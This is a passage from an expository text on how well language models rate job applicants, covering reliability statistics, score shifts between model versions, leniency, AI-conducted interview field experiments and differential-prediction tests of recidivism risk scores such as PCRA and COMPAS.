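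The experts' lower figure measures agreement among 15 different people who each rated once, whereas the models' figures measure one model's consistency across three runs. Averaging over the experts raises their ICC to about .79 because one person's quirks partly cancel another's, but averaging three runs of one model leaves in the quirks they share.

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, varied both the model and the prompt. Aspiring school principals in Tennessee gave 124 answers in structured interviews about how they would hire effective teachers, and 188 written answers to a related question. Six models scored the answers against a detailed rubric under three kinds of prompt. The first gave only instructions, the second added examples, and the third also gave the reasoning behind each example's score.

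On the written answers, adding examples raised the average ICC between models and human scorers by .07, and adding the reasoning as well raised it by .10. The strongest models gained least, with increases of at most .03 for Claude Sonnet 4 and .06 for GPT-5. Models and human scorers agreed more on concrete points, such as whether the person prioritized a candidate's experience, than on how convincing the reasoning was. The interview answers showed the same patterns. In a trial with 50 runs per model, the average score stabilized after about ten runs.

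The better models often agreed with the average human rating more closely than the human scorers agreed with one another. This is partly because an average is less noisy than a single scorer's rating. If two scorers' ratings correlate .60, a third, equally good scorer's ratings will correlate about .67 with their average.

Rubin and Grissom also had the models output a confidence rating for each score. About nine in ten of these ratings fell between 0.6 and 1.0, and higher scores tended to come with higher confidence ratings. Variation across repeated runs was a better guide to which answers a person should reread.

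### The same ranking, a different shortlist

A new version of a model can rank applicants in the same order as the old one and still change who gets an interview. For example, if an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 and the vendor's update lowers all the scores, some applicants who would have been interviewed may now fall below the cutoff.

| Applicant | Old version | New version |
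|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 75 |
| B | 78 | 69 |
| C | 72 | 63 |
| D | 66 | 57 |
| E | 60 | 51 |

The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. An employer that always takes the top two would choose A and B with either version. An employer that uses the cut-off would pass A, B and C with the old version but only A with the new one. If the update arrives halfway through recruitment, the old version might pass C with 72 on Monday and the new one fail B with 69 on Tuesday, although both versions rank B above C.

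Unlike the correlation, the ICC detects this problem. The variance between applicants is 90, the variance between versions is 40.5 and the residual variance is zero, so the ICC is 90/130.5, or .69. Some forms of the ICC leave out the variance between raters (here, the versions) and would give 1.00, so a vendor that reports an ICC should say which form it used.

In practice, changing the model can shift scores unevenly. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), two Claude models scored 3,666 job tasks, rather than people, for how far AI could help with them. The two sets of scores correlated .76, and the larger model scored 8.6 points higher on average. On individual tasks, the gap ranged up to about 35 points above or below that average. Economists can remove the average difference by standardizing the scores, but a shift like that would matter a great deal to applicants near a cut-off.

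Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found a more extreme case in ratings of AI-written answers to work tasks. All 33 language model set-ups ordered the answers better than chance, but the share each rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Human workers rated 61.1% acceptable.

Before switching to a new version of a model, an employer can guard against a shift like the one in the table by scoring a few hundred saved answers with the new version and resetting the cut-off. Testing companies do something similar when they replace one form of an exam with another. Resetting the cut-off doesn't correct changes in how applicants rank, and if the ranking changes a lot, the old validity evidence may no longer apply.

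### Leniency, and what reduces it

Supervisors who rate their staff on a five-point scale rarely use the bottom two points and give most employees the middle rating or the one above it. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether the language model GPT-5-mini does the same.

The researchers first asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt named each executive and company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. On a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% got the middle rating. The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to executives in the worst 20%, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. It gave a 1 to 0.2% of them (one executive out of about 500) and a 2 to 3.4%. The average rating was 3.57, compared with the 3 that following the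 instruction would have produced.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model picked up this pattern from human writing about leaders, which is mostly positive. Uncertainty could also explain part of it, but not why the ratings were lopsided. A rater who knows little about an executive has good reason to guess near the middle, which would leave few ratings in the top category as well as the bottom one.

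Rating executives in groups of five spread the ratings out, mostly upwards. The average rating increased, and the share of executives rated 1 rose only to 0.8%.

In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without being given the intended level. When it rated applications one at a time on the scale with verbal labels, it typically gave the worst ones a 2 or 3. When it rated five at once, with instructions on what share to place in each category, it placed about 20% in each.

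Ratings of single applications on the verbal scale missed the intended quality by about 0.75 points on average. Stating the shares spread the ratings evenly but made almost no difference to this error. Rating in groups of five reduced the error by about 0.2 points. An instruction about shares can therefore give the ratings a plausible spread without putting the right people in each category, and it would be a bad instruction for a shortlist on which everyone is good. Group rating also has a drawback for hiring, since an applicant's score may fall because the other four in the group are strong. The study is an easy test in one respect, because the same model determined what a good application looks like and rated the applications.

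The third study had a known right answer. Online workers had typed the text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. A rater saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%) and the spread, and had to estimate the worker's result over all ten pages. One page is a noisy sample, so the best estimate lies between the page result and the general average. For a worker with 3 out of 10 on the page, GPT-5-mini's ratings followed

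20.2 + .525 × 30 ≈ 36

which is very close to the best estimate. Human raters in the original experiment averaged about 35 for such a worker. When they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus, they averaged about 45. The bonus had no effect on the model's ratings. People also differed greatly from one another: the page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 99% for the model's. The model's average error was smaller by about 9 points without the bonus and 13 points with it.

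Telling the model how people in general had performed reduced its leniency more than anything else the researchers tried. With this information, the model sorted individual workers into fifths quite well without needing groups, though on the verbal scale it still gave 56.5% of them the middle rating. However, the task required the model to combine a number with an average, not to judge the quality of anything. This resembles rating call-centre agents by the share of bills they resolve, whereas rating how well an agent calmed an angry caller is closer to rating the chief executives.

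### Nine models and ten interview answers

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, a July 2026 preprint, collected 4,600 ratings that nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave to interview answers. The scale ran from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The models chose "Leaning Hire" 77% of the time and "Strong Hire" 0.4% of the time, and they never chose "No Hire".

The preprint's design can't support its interpretation of this as a failure to use the scale. All the ratings were of ten answers, one for each of ten common questions, from a popular online collection for interview preparation. A good rater should find few very bad answers among them. Testing whether a model will use the bottom category requires some answers that deserve it, as job applications in Rilke and Sliwka's study did.

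The similarity of the answers also affects the reliability figures, which ranged from an ICC of .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to .85 for GPT-5.4-pro. GPT-5.4-mini had an ICC of only .34, even though its repeated ratings of an answer were all identical in 60% to 80% of cases. Its ratings differed so little between answers that a small amount of noise made up most of the variation. The same model might have a much higher ICC with real applicants, who range from very weak to excellent.

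The differences between versions are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. A consistent gap of a full point would matter to any applicant near the hiring cutoff. The rankings of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro correlated only .31, compared with .87 for one pair of models from different companies, though ten answers are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely. The makers' largest models gave lower ratings on all ten answers, by 0.31 points on average. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether the lower or higher ratings were more accurate.

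The preprint also reports that one answer could get ratings two points apart depending on the type of question. But each question had its own answer, so the difference may reflect the quality of the answers instead.

### Rating finished work

The best evidence for language models as raters concerns written work. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026, in *Personnel Psychology*) compared ratings of 744 pieces of knowledge work by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with ratings by human evaluators, and measured both against the consensus of outside experts. The models' ratings correlated up to .62 with the experts' consensus, while the pooled human ratings correlated .50. By the arcsine formula, a model at .62 would agree with the experts about which of two random pieces is better 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the pooled evaluators.

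This design is fairer than scoring a model by its agreement with the people it might replace, because neither the model nor those people supplied the standard. The .62 is the most successful model's result, so an employer choosing a model in advance might do slightly worse. But newer models generally did better than older ones, and models better than those tested have since been released.

Newer models were also less prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person on one point raises ratings on others. The 2024 version of *From Text to Insight* tested only GPT-4 and found clear halo effects, much like those of human raters.

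Someone rating finished work can assess the work itself, while an interviewer must infer how an applicant will handle future calls from the applicant's account of past ones. The .62 therefore supports using a model to help assess reports or analyses, but provides much less evidence about scoring interviews. Even for written work, experts might think highly of a report that turned out to be of no use to the client.

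### Why averaging may not help

An employer concerned about one model's errors might average the scores of five models. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but not those they share. Language models learn from similar text, so all five may give higher scores to a polished story with a clear beginning and end, whether or not the applicant is good at handling angry callers.

Suppose each model's scores correlate v with job performance and c with every other model's scores. When each set of scores has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of k sets has a covariance of kv with performance and a variance of k + k(k − 1)c. The validity of the average is therefore

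v × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

With a validity of .30 for each model alone, averaging five sets of scores gives these results:

| Correlation between sets of scores | Reliability of the average | Validity of the average |
|---|---|---|
| .95, as for repeated runs of one model | .99 | .31 |
| .80, as for similar models | .95 | .33 |
| .40, as for raters with mostly separate errors | .77 | .42 |

The most consistent panel is the least valid, because each member's ratings add almost nothing to the others'. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) similarly treats high agreement among models scoring student work as evidence that they are consistent, but not necessarily that they agree with people. But averaging sometimes helps, as it did with the personality scores in Wright and colleagues' study.

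Averaging can't remove a bias in one direction either. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, 29 of the 33 set-ups gave lower ratings than the workers did, so their average would also be too low.

Shared error can be mistaken for validity. If an employer uses the same language model to score interviews and to rate the written work of the people it hires, and the model gives higher scores to a certain style of prose, people who use that style will score higher on both. The resulting correlation will look like evidence that the interview predicts performance. An employer can avoid this by taking the criterion from another source, such as the share of customers who don't have to call again.

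### When the scorer should leave a case undecided

Some interview answers don't contain enough information to judge. An applicant who never mentions checking the customer's account may have forgotten to say so, while one who describes guessing at the balance has shown bad practice. Both answers can easily get a 2 on a scoring scale. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) used synthetic interview answers to test procedures that separate these cases and let the system defer a decision.

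In the simplest procedure, a language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria, and middling averages led to deferral. Another had the model classify the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. A third added a check that the model's supporting quotations really appeared in the answer. The last also compared three wordings of the same answer and deferred all of them unless they led to the same decision. These are the results for 216 test answers:

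| Procedure | Answers decided | Disagreements with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 154 (71%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence classification | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| With quotation check | 195 (90%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| With quotation and wording checks | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) |

The procedure that decided the fewest cases had the lowest error rate, so the last column is misleading by itself. Evidence classification decided 46 more answers than scoring alone and had six more disagreements, or roughly one for every eight extra decisions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong decision is and whether a recruiter has time for the deferred cases.

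The wording check withheld 11 further decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. In each of those ten cases, two wordings had led to "advance" and the third to a deferral, which was enough to withhold the decision. The check had done better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld disagreed with the reference. Inconsistency between wordings is therefore a rather weak sign that a decision is wrong.

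None of these percentages is an error rate for real interviews, because GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the answers and the reference decisions came mostly from AI-assisted labelling with the same family of models. A mistake common to that family would count as correct. Alsayed acknowledges this and claims only to have measured what the extra checks cost. The distinction between missing and negative evidence is still useful, because a human interviewer would respond to missing evidence by asking another question.

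### Scores checked against work outcomes

Very few studies have compared a general-purpose model's interview scores with what people do at work. Couvillion's (2025) Auburn University dissertation, *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, did so for workplace competencies. Predictive models of the kind HireVue uses were trained on answers from 636 full-time employees recruited online. Both these models and language models then scored answers from a test sample of 103 full-time employees in part-time MBA classes in China.

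The language models' scores had better convergent and discriminant validity than the trained models' scores. They also had more incremental criterion-related validity, meaning that they improved the prediction of outcomes more when added to other measures. This is encouraging for employers who have no rated answers to train on. But the trained models had to transfer from online workers to MBA students in another country, a shift the language models didn't face because they had no training sample. The test sample was also small. With 103 people, a correlation of .24 has a 95% confidence interval from about .05 to .41, which is wide enough to make two scoring methods hard to tell apart.

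Sylvara and colleagues had about twice as many participants but only self-reported outcomes, and neither sample is close in size to HireVue's. An employer with recordings of past interviews could add to this evidence without waiting for new hires. It could use a language model to score the transcripts, then correlate the scores with its existing performance records.

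## Field experiments in which AI conducts the interview

Nearly all the systems described so far judge existing material, such as a recording, a résumé or a report. An AI system can also conduct the interview, asking questions aloud and following up on the answers. An interviewer can be good at drawing out information but poor at judging it, so evidence that AI interviews people well is not evidence that it judges them well.

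### Call-centre hiring in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter. For the other 13,396, it let the applicant choose.

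Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. The guide has up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, career goals and experience. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale and decided whether to make an offer.

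The table compares the two groups that had no choice of interviewer. The percentages are shares of all applicants in each group. The last row comes from subtracting the third row's counts from the second row's.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |
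| Started but left within a month | 1.01% | 1.20% | 19% |

The first three differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also surprised PSG's recruiters. In a survey, 48% had expected applicants interviewed by AI to have lower retention, and only 13% had expected higher retention.

The 17% increase in retention reflects more people starting work after AI interviews, not a higher chance that new staff would stay. Of those who started, 82% were still there a month later in both groups (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews).

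That is still a good result, because an employer that hires more people from the same pool usually has to accept weaker ones. The AI interviews may have given recruiters better information. Or recruiters may have been rejecting many people who would have stayed as long as anyone else, in which case making more offers after human interviews would have worked too. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third group, in which applicants have human interviews but recruiters lower their standard until they make as many offers as in the AI group.

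Staying for a month is also a limited measure of performance. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. According to Zhao and Wei, only some of the hires had performance records, and the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. The differences in performance were neither statistically significant nor economically meaningful. This makes a large drop in quality less likely, but it isn't evidence that AI interviews led to better workers.

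### What the AI interviews contained

Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to classify interview transcripts from 34,109 applications. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Some of this gap probably arose because human recruiters more often ended interviews early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the job. They did so in about 25% of their interviews, compared with about 7% for the AI. The AI interviews were only slightly more likely to cover at least eight topics and open and close naturally (42% compared with 39%). Applicants refused to go on talking to an AI in 5% of the AI interviews, and the system failed in 7%.

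Jabarian and Henkel also found that, in human-led interviews, applicants who had more exchanges with the interviewer were more likely to get a job offer. Those who asked many questions or often made small sounds of agreement were less likely to get one. The AI interviews had more exchanges, fewer questions from applicants and fewer sounds of agreement, so the researchers conclude that they produced more "hiring-relevant" information.

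In that analysis, information is relevant if it predicts a recruiter's decision. The résumé studies that tried to predict whom recruiters would interview used the same limited standard. A recruiter may like applicants who keep a conversation going, whether or not they are better at explaining a bill. A stronger test would compare how well recruiters' ratings predict later job performance after AI interviews and after human ones.

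Recruiters gave interview ratings less weight when the AI had conducted the interview. For applicants who came to PSG's offices, a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points after a recruiter's interview, but by only 7 points after an AI interview. Recruiters also relied more on the English test after AI interviews. They may have distrusted interviews they hadn't conducted, but this pattern does not support the idea that better information explains the extra offers.

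### Gathering information and judging people

Human recruiters, not the AI, scored the applicants and decided whom to hire in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that hiring can work at least as well when AI asks the questions and people judge the answers as when people do both. It doesn't show how accurate the AI's own judgements would be.

The researchers' preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), is consistent with this narrower claim because it concerns the effectiveness of the hiring process. Henkel's university, Erasmus University Rotterdam, accurately reports in *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews* that AI can conduct interviews at a similar level to recruiters. The headline of *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), from the recruitment trade publication ERE, is also defensible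 if "outperformed" refers only to conducting interviews.

Other accounts claim more. According to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, AI agents "do a better job than humans of detecting hiring-relevant signals". But the AI only elicited the answers, and the recruiters had to detect any signals in them. The article also reports that, among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for at least 30 days. The paper's 6% is for everyone who accepted an offer, whether or not they started. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian cites this 6% to suggest that the AI may be detecting people who are likely to stay, though he also stresses that human recruiters make the decisions.

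The whole 6% comes from more people turning up for work after accepting an offer (73% compared with 69%). Better interviews could still be the reason. For example, an applicant who has talked through the commute and the night shifts may be less likely to accept a job and then change their mind. But that effect would come from the conversation and would not require the AI to judge anyone.

FactoryFix's *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?* makes the strongest claim. It presents the experiment as "data-driven validation" of the company's own AI recruiting software for industrial jobs, which FactoryFix says delivers "more qualified candidates". The experiment, conducted in the Philippines, tested another company's AI interviewer on applicants for customer-service jobs. Because validity is specific to a particular use, FactoryFix would need evidence for its own software and jobs even if the AI in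 the experiment had made every hiring decision.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study was finished, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the company's chief AI economist.

### Recruiters with and without an AI report

In another pair of experiments, the AI did judge people, although humans still chose whom to hire. The recruitment platform micro1 uses an AI interviewer that talks to each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes and gives those applying for technical jobs a short coding task. It then rates the applicant on each required skill, using a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether a report of these ratings helps recruiters choose, in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (first circulated as *Better Together*). Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

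In the first experiment, micro1 invited all 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. The researchers randomly divided those who completed it into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each person's résumé and an automated résumé score, while recruiters for the other also saw the AI report. Together, the two sets of recruiters shortlisted 140 people. A hiring manager who did not know which group a candidate came from interviewed the 108 who turned up. If the 32 who didn't turn up count as failures, 29% of those shortlisted without the report passed, compared with 46% with it.

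The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34, so the true effect could be small. Each recruiter worked in only one condition, and the largest set of candidates any of them received was 266, the entire group without reports for one of the jobs. If only a few recruiters took part, some of the effect may reflect differences between the recruiters.

The second experiment tested the whole procedure for one junior programming job with 34,493 applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process that included the AI interview and 8,957 to one that didn't. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 from the AI process (54%) and 12 from the other (34%). A gap of seven people could easily be due to chance. The recruiters who used the AI process also had a much larger pool of applicants, which by one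 simulation could account for 4.5 of the 20 percentage points between the two pass rates.

In both experiments, the recruiters had a fixed number of places to fill, so the AI groups could not do better simply by advancing more people, as was possible in the Philippines experiment.

The report seems to help by checking applicants' résumés. About 21% of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent programmer reviewed 60 of the transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings and agreed with 96% of its judgements about whether a person had shown any proficiency. In all seven disagreements, the programmer was stricter than the AI. This is good evidence that the AI can recognize when someone knows nothing about a programming tool, but that is much easier than distinguishing a competent programmer from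 an excellent one.

### Who drops out

Three quarters of the applicants micro1 invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Résumé scores, education, experience and sex together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants five months later. A new job appeared on the profiles of 16% of those who dropped out and 21% of those who completed the interview but failed it. They suggest that people who complete the interview are more serious about finding work.

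That filter measures something other than programming skill, though an employer may still welcome it. A parent with two jobs may drop out for reasons unrelated to motivation. AI interviews also shift work onto applicants, who by the researchers' estimate spent about 53 hours on them for each hour that recruiters saved.

Applicants in the other group only had to upload a résumé, so the AI may not be what put people off. A 40-minute interview with a person might have lost many applicants too. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), another field experiment, studied recorded interviews assessed by AI. Aka and colleagues report that requiring such an interview reduced the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, and that it deterred women and the most qualified applicants most. If good applicants leave, a procedure can produce worse hires even when the AI perfectly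 judges everyone who remains.

In the Philippines, 78% of applicants offered a choice between the AI and a recruiter picked the AI. They scored lower on both tests than those who picked the recruiter. An employer could therefore treat the choice as a sign of how well applicants would score and use it against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on data from the same experiment, in which weaker applicants are worse off once employers take the choice into account.

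### Predicting another interview

Aka and colleagues also examined 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles who had completed an AI interview and a final interview with a hiring manager. They trained one statistical model on résumé scores and other conventional information, and a second on the same information plus the AI's ratings. Adding the ratings raised the AUC, the measure used in the résumé studies, from .80 to .86 on candidates held back for testing. For junior roles, it rose from .62 to .79.

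The gain for junior roles is large, and it makes sense that an interview adds most when a résumé is short. But recruiters had already seen the AI reports and decided whom to advance, so these figures may not hold for all applicants. Some hiring managers may also have heard about the AI's ratings before deciding, which would contaminate the criterion.

The outcome is also another interview, so someone who talks confidently about code but writes it poorly may impress both the AI and the manager. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on productivity or retention after hiring. Their evidence supports using the AI report to predict who will pass a hiring manager's interview. The report's value for predicting job performance depends on how well those managers judge candidates.

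### The applicants nobody hired

An employer with good performance records still learns only about the people it hires. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the electricity company and an AI system gives half of them high scores. The third column of this table shows what would happen if the company hired everyone, which the company can't know.

| AI score | Applicants | Would do well if hired | Actually hired | Did well |
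|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 300 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Low | 500 | 150 (30%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |

A high scorer is twice as likely as a low scorer to be good at the job. The company hires 100 high scorers more or less at random, and 20 low scorers whom a recruiter picked because their former managers praised them. These 20 are exceptional for reasons unrelated to their scores. In the company's records, the low scorers therefore do better than the high scorers, which makes the AI seem worse than useless.

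The opposite error is also possible. If recruiters check references carefully for high scorers but hire low scorers only when they are desperate for staff, a worthless score will seem to predict performance. The usual correction for range restriction doesn't fix either error, because it assumes that the employer selected on information in the records.

Of the 500 low scorers, 15 did well, five did not, and the outcomes of the other 480 are unknown. Without further assumptions, the share of all low scorers who would do well could be anywhere from 3% (15 of 500) to 99% (495 of 500). Hiring more high scorers would not narrow that range.

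### Three ways to fill the gap

One solution is to randomly assign applicants to different hiring procedures, as PSG did. The employer can then compare the number of successful hires per 1,000 applicants without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, because a rejected applicant adds no successful hire. The employer also has to count unsuccessful hires, since a procedure that hired everybody would produce the largest number of successful hires. In the Philippines, the AI procedure led to about 8 more hires per 1,000 applicants who stayed for a month, and about 2 more who started and then left.

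This method tests the whole procedure. To test the AI's judgement, the employer would have to let the AI decide for one random group of applicants and recruiters decide for another, with the same interviews and the same number of offers in both. This would show which chose better, but not how well the AI's scores predict performance across the whole range of applicants.

Hiring some low scorers at random provides that information directly. Suppose the electricity company hires 50 of the 500 low scorers by lottery, whatever their references say. About 15 of them should do well, a rate of 30% with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 43%. That is clearly below the 60% for high scorers, so the company would no longer conclude that the score works backwards.

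The lottery means the company gives up about 15 good agents, because hiring 50 more high scorers instead would have produced about 30. The company also has to tell some high scorers that they lost a job to someone with a lower score. It can reduce these drawbacks by limiting the lottery to people just below the cut-off, but then it learns only about them. Even that would be irresponsible when hiring surgeons or pilots if the score measured anything related to safety. The supervisors who rate the new agents should not know who was hired through the lottery.

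An employer that won't hire at random may be able to learn from differences between its recruiters. Suppose two recruiters each receive 200 applicants in rotation, so their pools are similar. The strict recruiter hires 20 people, and 16 stay for a year. The lenient one hires 40, and 28 stay. The lenient recruiter's 20 extra hires added 12 people who stayed. This suggests that applicants who meet only the lenient standard have about a 60% chance of staying, compared with 80% for those who meet the strict one.

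The company can use the same records to test an AI judge. It has the AI score the interviews of the lenient recruiter's 40 hires, whose outcomes are already known, and drops the 20 with the lowest scores. If 18 of the remaining 20 stayed, the AI would have done better than the strict recruiter, 16 of whose 20 hires stayed. A real test would need far more people, because a difference of two could easily be luck.

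This approach requires no bad hires, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The 60% figure is correct only if the lenient recruiter would also have hired everyone the strict one did. If the two look for different qualities, the figure mixes several kinds of applicant. The approach also assumes that recruiters affect how long people stay only through whom they hire, and not, for example, by describing the job more honestly. It provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiter would reject.

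PSG's records are well suited to this kind of test. The company assigned applicants to recruiters in rotation, and Jabarian and Henkel found large differences in how often recruiters made offers. Recruiters who made offers more often after human interviews also did so after AI interviews, and the two rates correlated at .87. Some of the differences may come from local applicant pools or the particular jobs, so researchers would have to compare recruiters who were filling the same positions at the same site. They could then use a language model's scores for the stored transcripts to test whether AI can judge these applicants, not just interview them.

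## Recidivism risk scores and the test for differential prediction

Courts and probation services often have enough records to check whether a score predicts the same outcome for different groups, which employers rarely have. Many courts and probation services in the United States use risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, or recidivate, from facts such as age and criminal record. Police records later show who was arrested again, so researchers have run the employment psychologists' test for differential prediction on data from tens of thousands of people.

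### The regression test

The test for differential prediction comes from research on college admissions. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group if its predictions of an outcome it was designed to predict are consistently too high or too low for them. Cleary compared Black and White students at three integrated colleges, using an admissions test to predict their grades. At two colleges, the same regression line fitted both groups. At the third, a common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. The method is usually called the Cleary test, after the journal version, *Test Bias* (1968).

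The modern form fits one equation to everybody:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

The regression equation is Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG, where Y is the outcome, X is the score, and G is 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. Group A's line has intercept b0 and slope b1, and group B's has intercept b0 + b2 and slope b1 + b3. If b2 and b3 are both zero, a score predicts the same outcome in either group. If only b2 differs from zero, the lines are parallel, and group B's predicted outcome is higher or lower than group A's by the same amount at every score. If b3 differs from zero, an extra point changes the predicted outcome by a different amount in each group, so the gap between the groups depends on the score.

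Suppose the electricity company scores its billing agents and records the percentage of customers who don't have to call again. The table gives invented averages for group A and two possible versions of group B.

| Score | Group A | Group B, lower intercept | Group B, flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| 60 | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| 80 | 80% | 74% | 76% |

With the lower intercept, b2 is −6 and b3 is 0. If the groups are the same size and have the same spread of scores, a common line fitted to everyone runs halfway between the two groups' lines and predicts 67% at a score of 60. That is 3 points too high for group B and 3 points too low for group A, so an employer that hires by the common line favours group B. With the flatter slope, the common line overpredicts for group B's high scorers and underpredicts for its low scorers.

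In criminal justice a high score counts against a person, so overprediction harms them instead of helping. Reoffending is also a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers replace Y with the logarithm of the odds of reoffending. They usually fit a model with the score alone, then add the group, then the product of the two, and check whether each addition improves the prediction.

### A federal risk score

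US federal probation officers fill in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins supervision. Its fifteen items cover criminal history, work and education, social ties, drug and alcohol problems, and motivation to change, and the maximum total is 18 points. Officers use the total to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. The federal courts do not use the PCRA for sentencing.

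Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, ran the Cleary test on the PCRA. Their abstract gives a sample of 34,794 people, while the main analyses use 33,074. They matched 16,537 Black offenders with the same number of White offenders by age, sex and type of offence, and followed them for at least a year (nearly three years on average). These are the shares with a new arrest:

| PCRA risk class | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, White | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, White |
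|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The rates are close in every class. In the regressions, neither the slopes nor the intercepts differed significantly by race when the outcome was any arrest. When the outcome was violent arrest, the slopes were nearly identical, but White people's odds were 17% lower than those of Black people with the same score. A single regression line for both groups would therefore slightly overpredict violent arrest among White offenders.

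Skeem and Lowenkamp set the significance threshold at .001 because trivial differences can pass the usual .05 threshold in a sample this large. The slope difference for any arrest narrowly missed their threshold, with a chi-square of 10.64 against the required 10.83. In their fitted model, a White person's odds of arrest are 27% lower than a Black person's at a score of 0, about the same at 10 and somewhat higher at the top of the scale. The table shows the same crossover, which is probably real but small.

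Matching also made the test easier to pass. Among all 48,475 eligible people, White people's odds of violent arrest were 26% lower than those of Black people with the same score, and their odds of any arrest were 19% lower. These figures better describe the PCRA's practical use, because officers use it on people as they arrive, not on matched pairs. On this evidence, the PCRA does not appear to exaggerate Black people's risk of arrest and, if anything, understates it relative to White people's.

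Black offenders scored higher on average, by 0.34 standard deviations in the matched sample, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap. A higher average is not in itself evidence of bias, but it may greatly affect how an agency should use the score. Lowenkamp had helped construct the PCRA and worked for the courts' administrative office, which built it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial instrument, made by Northpointe (since renamed), that gives defendants risk scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and it explained its analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted a new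 offence within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
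| Scored low, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

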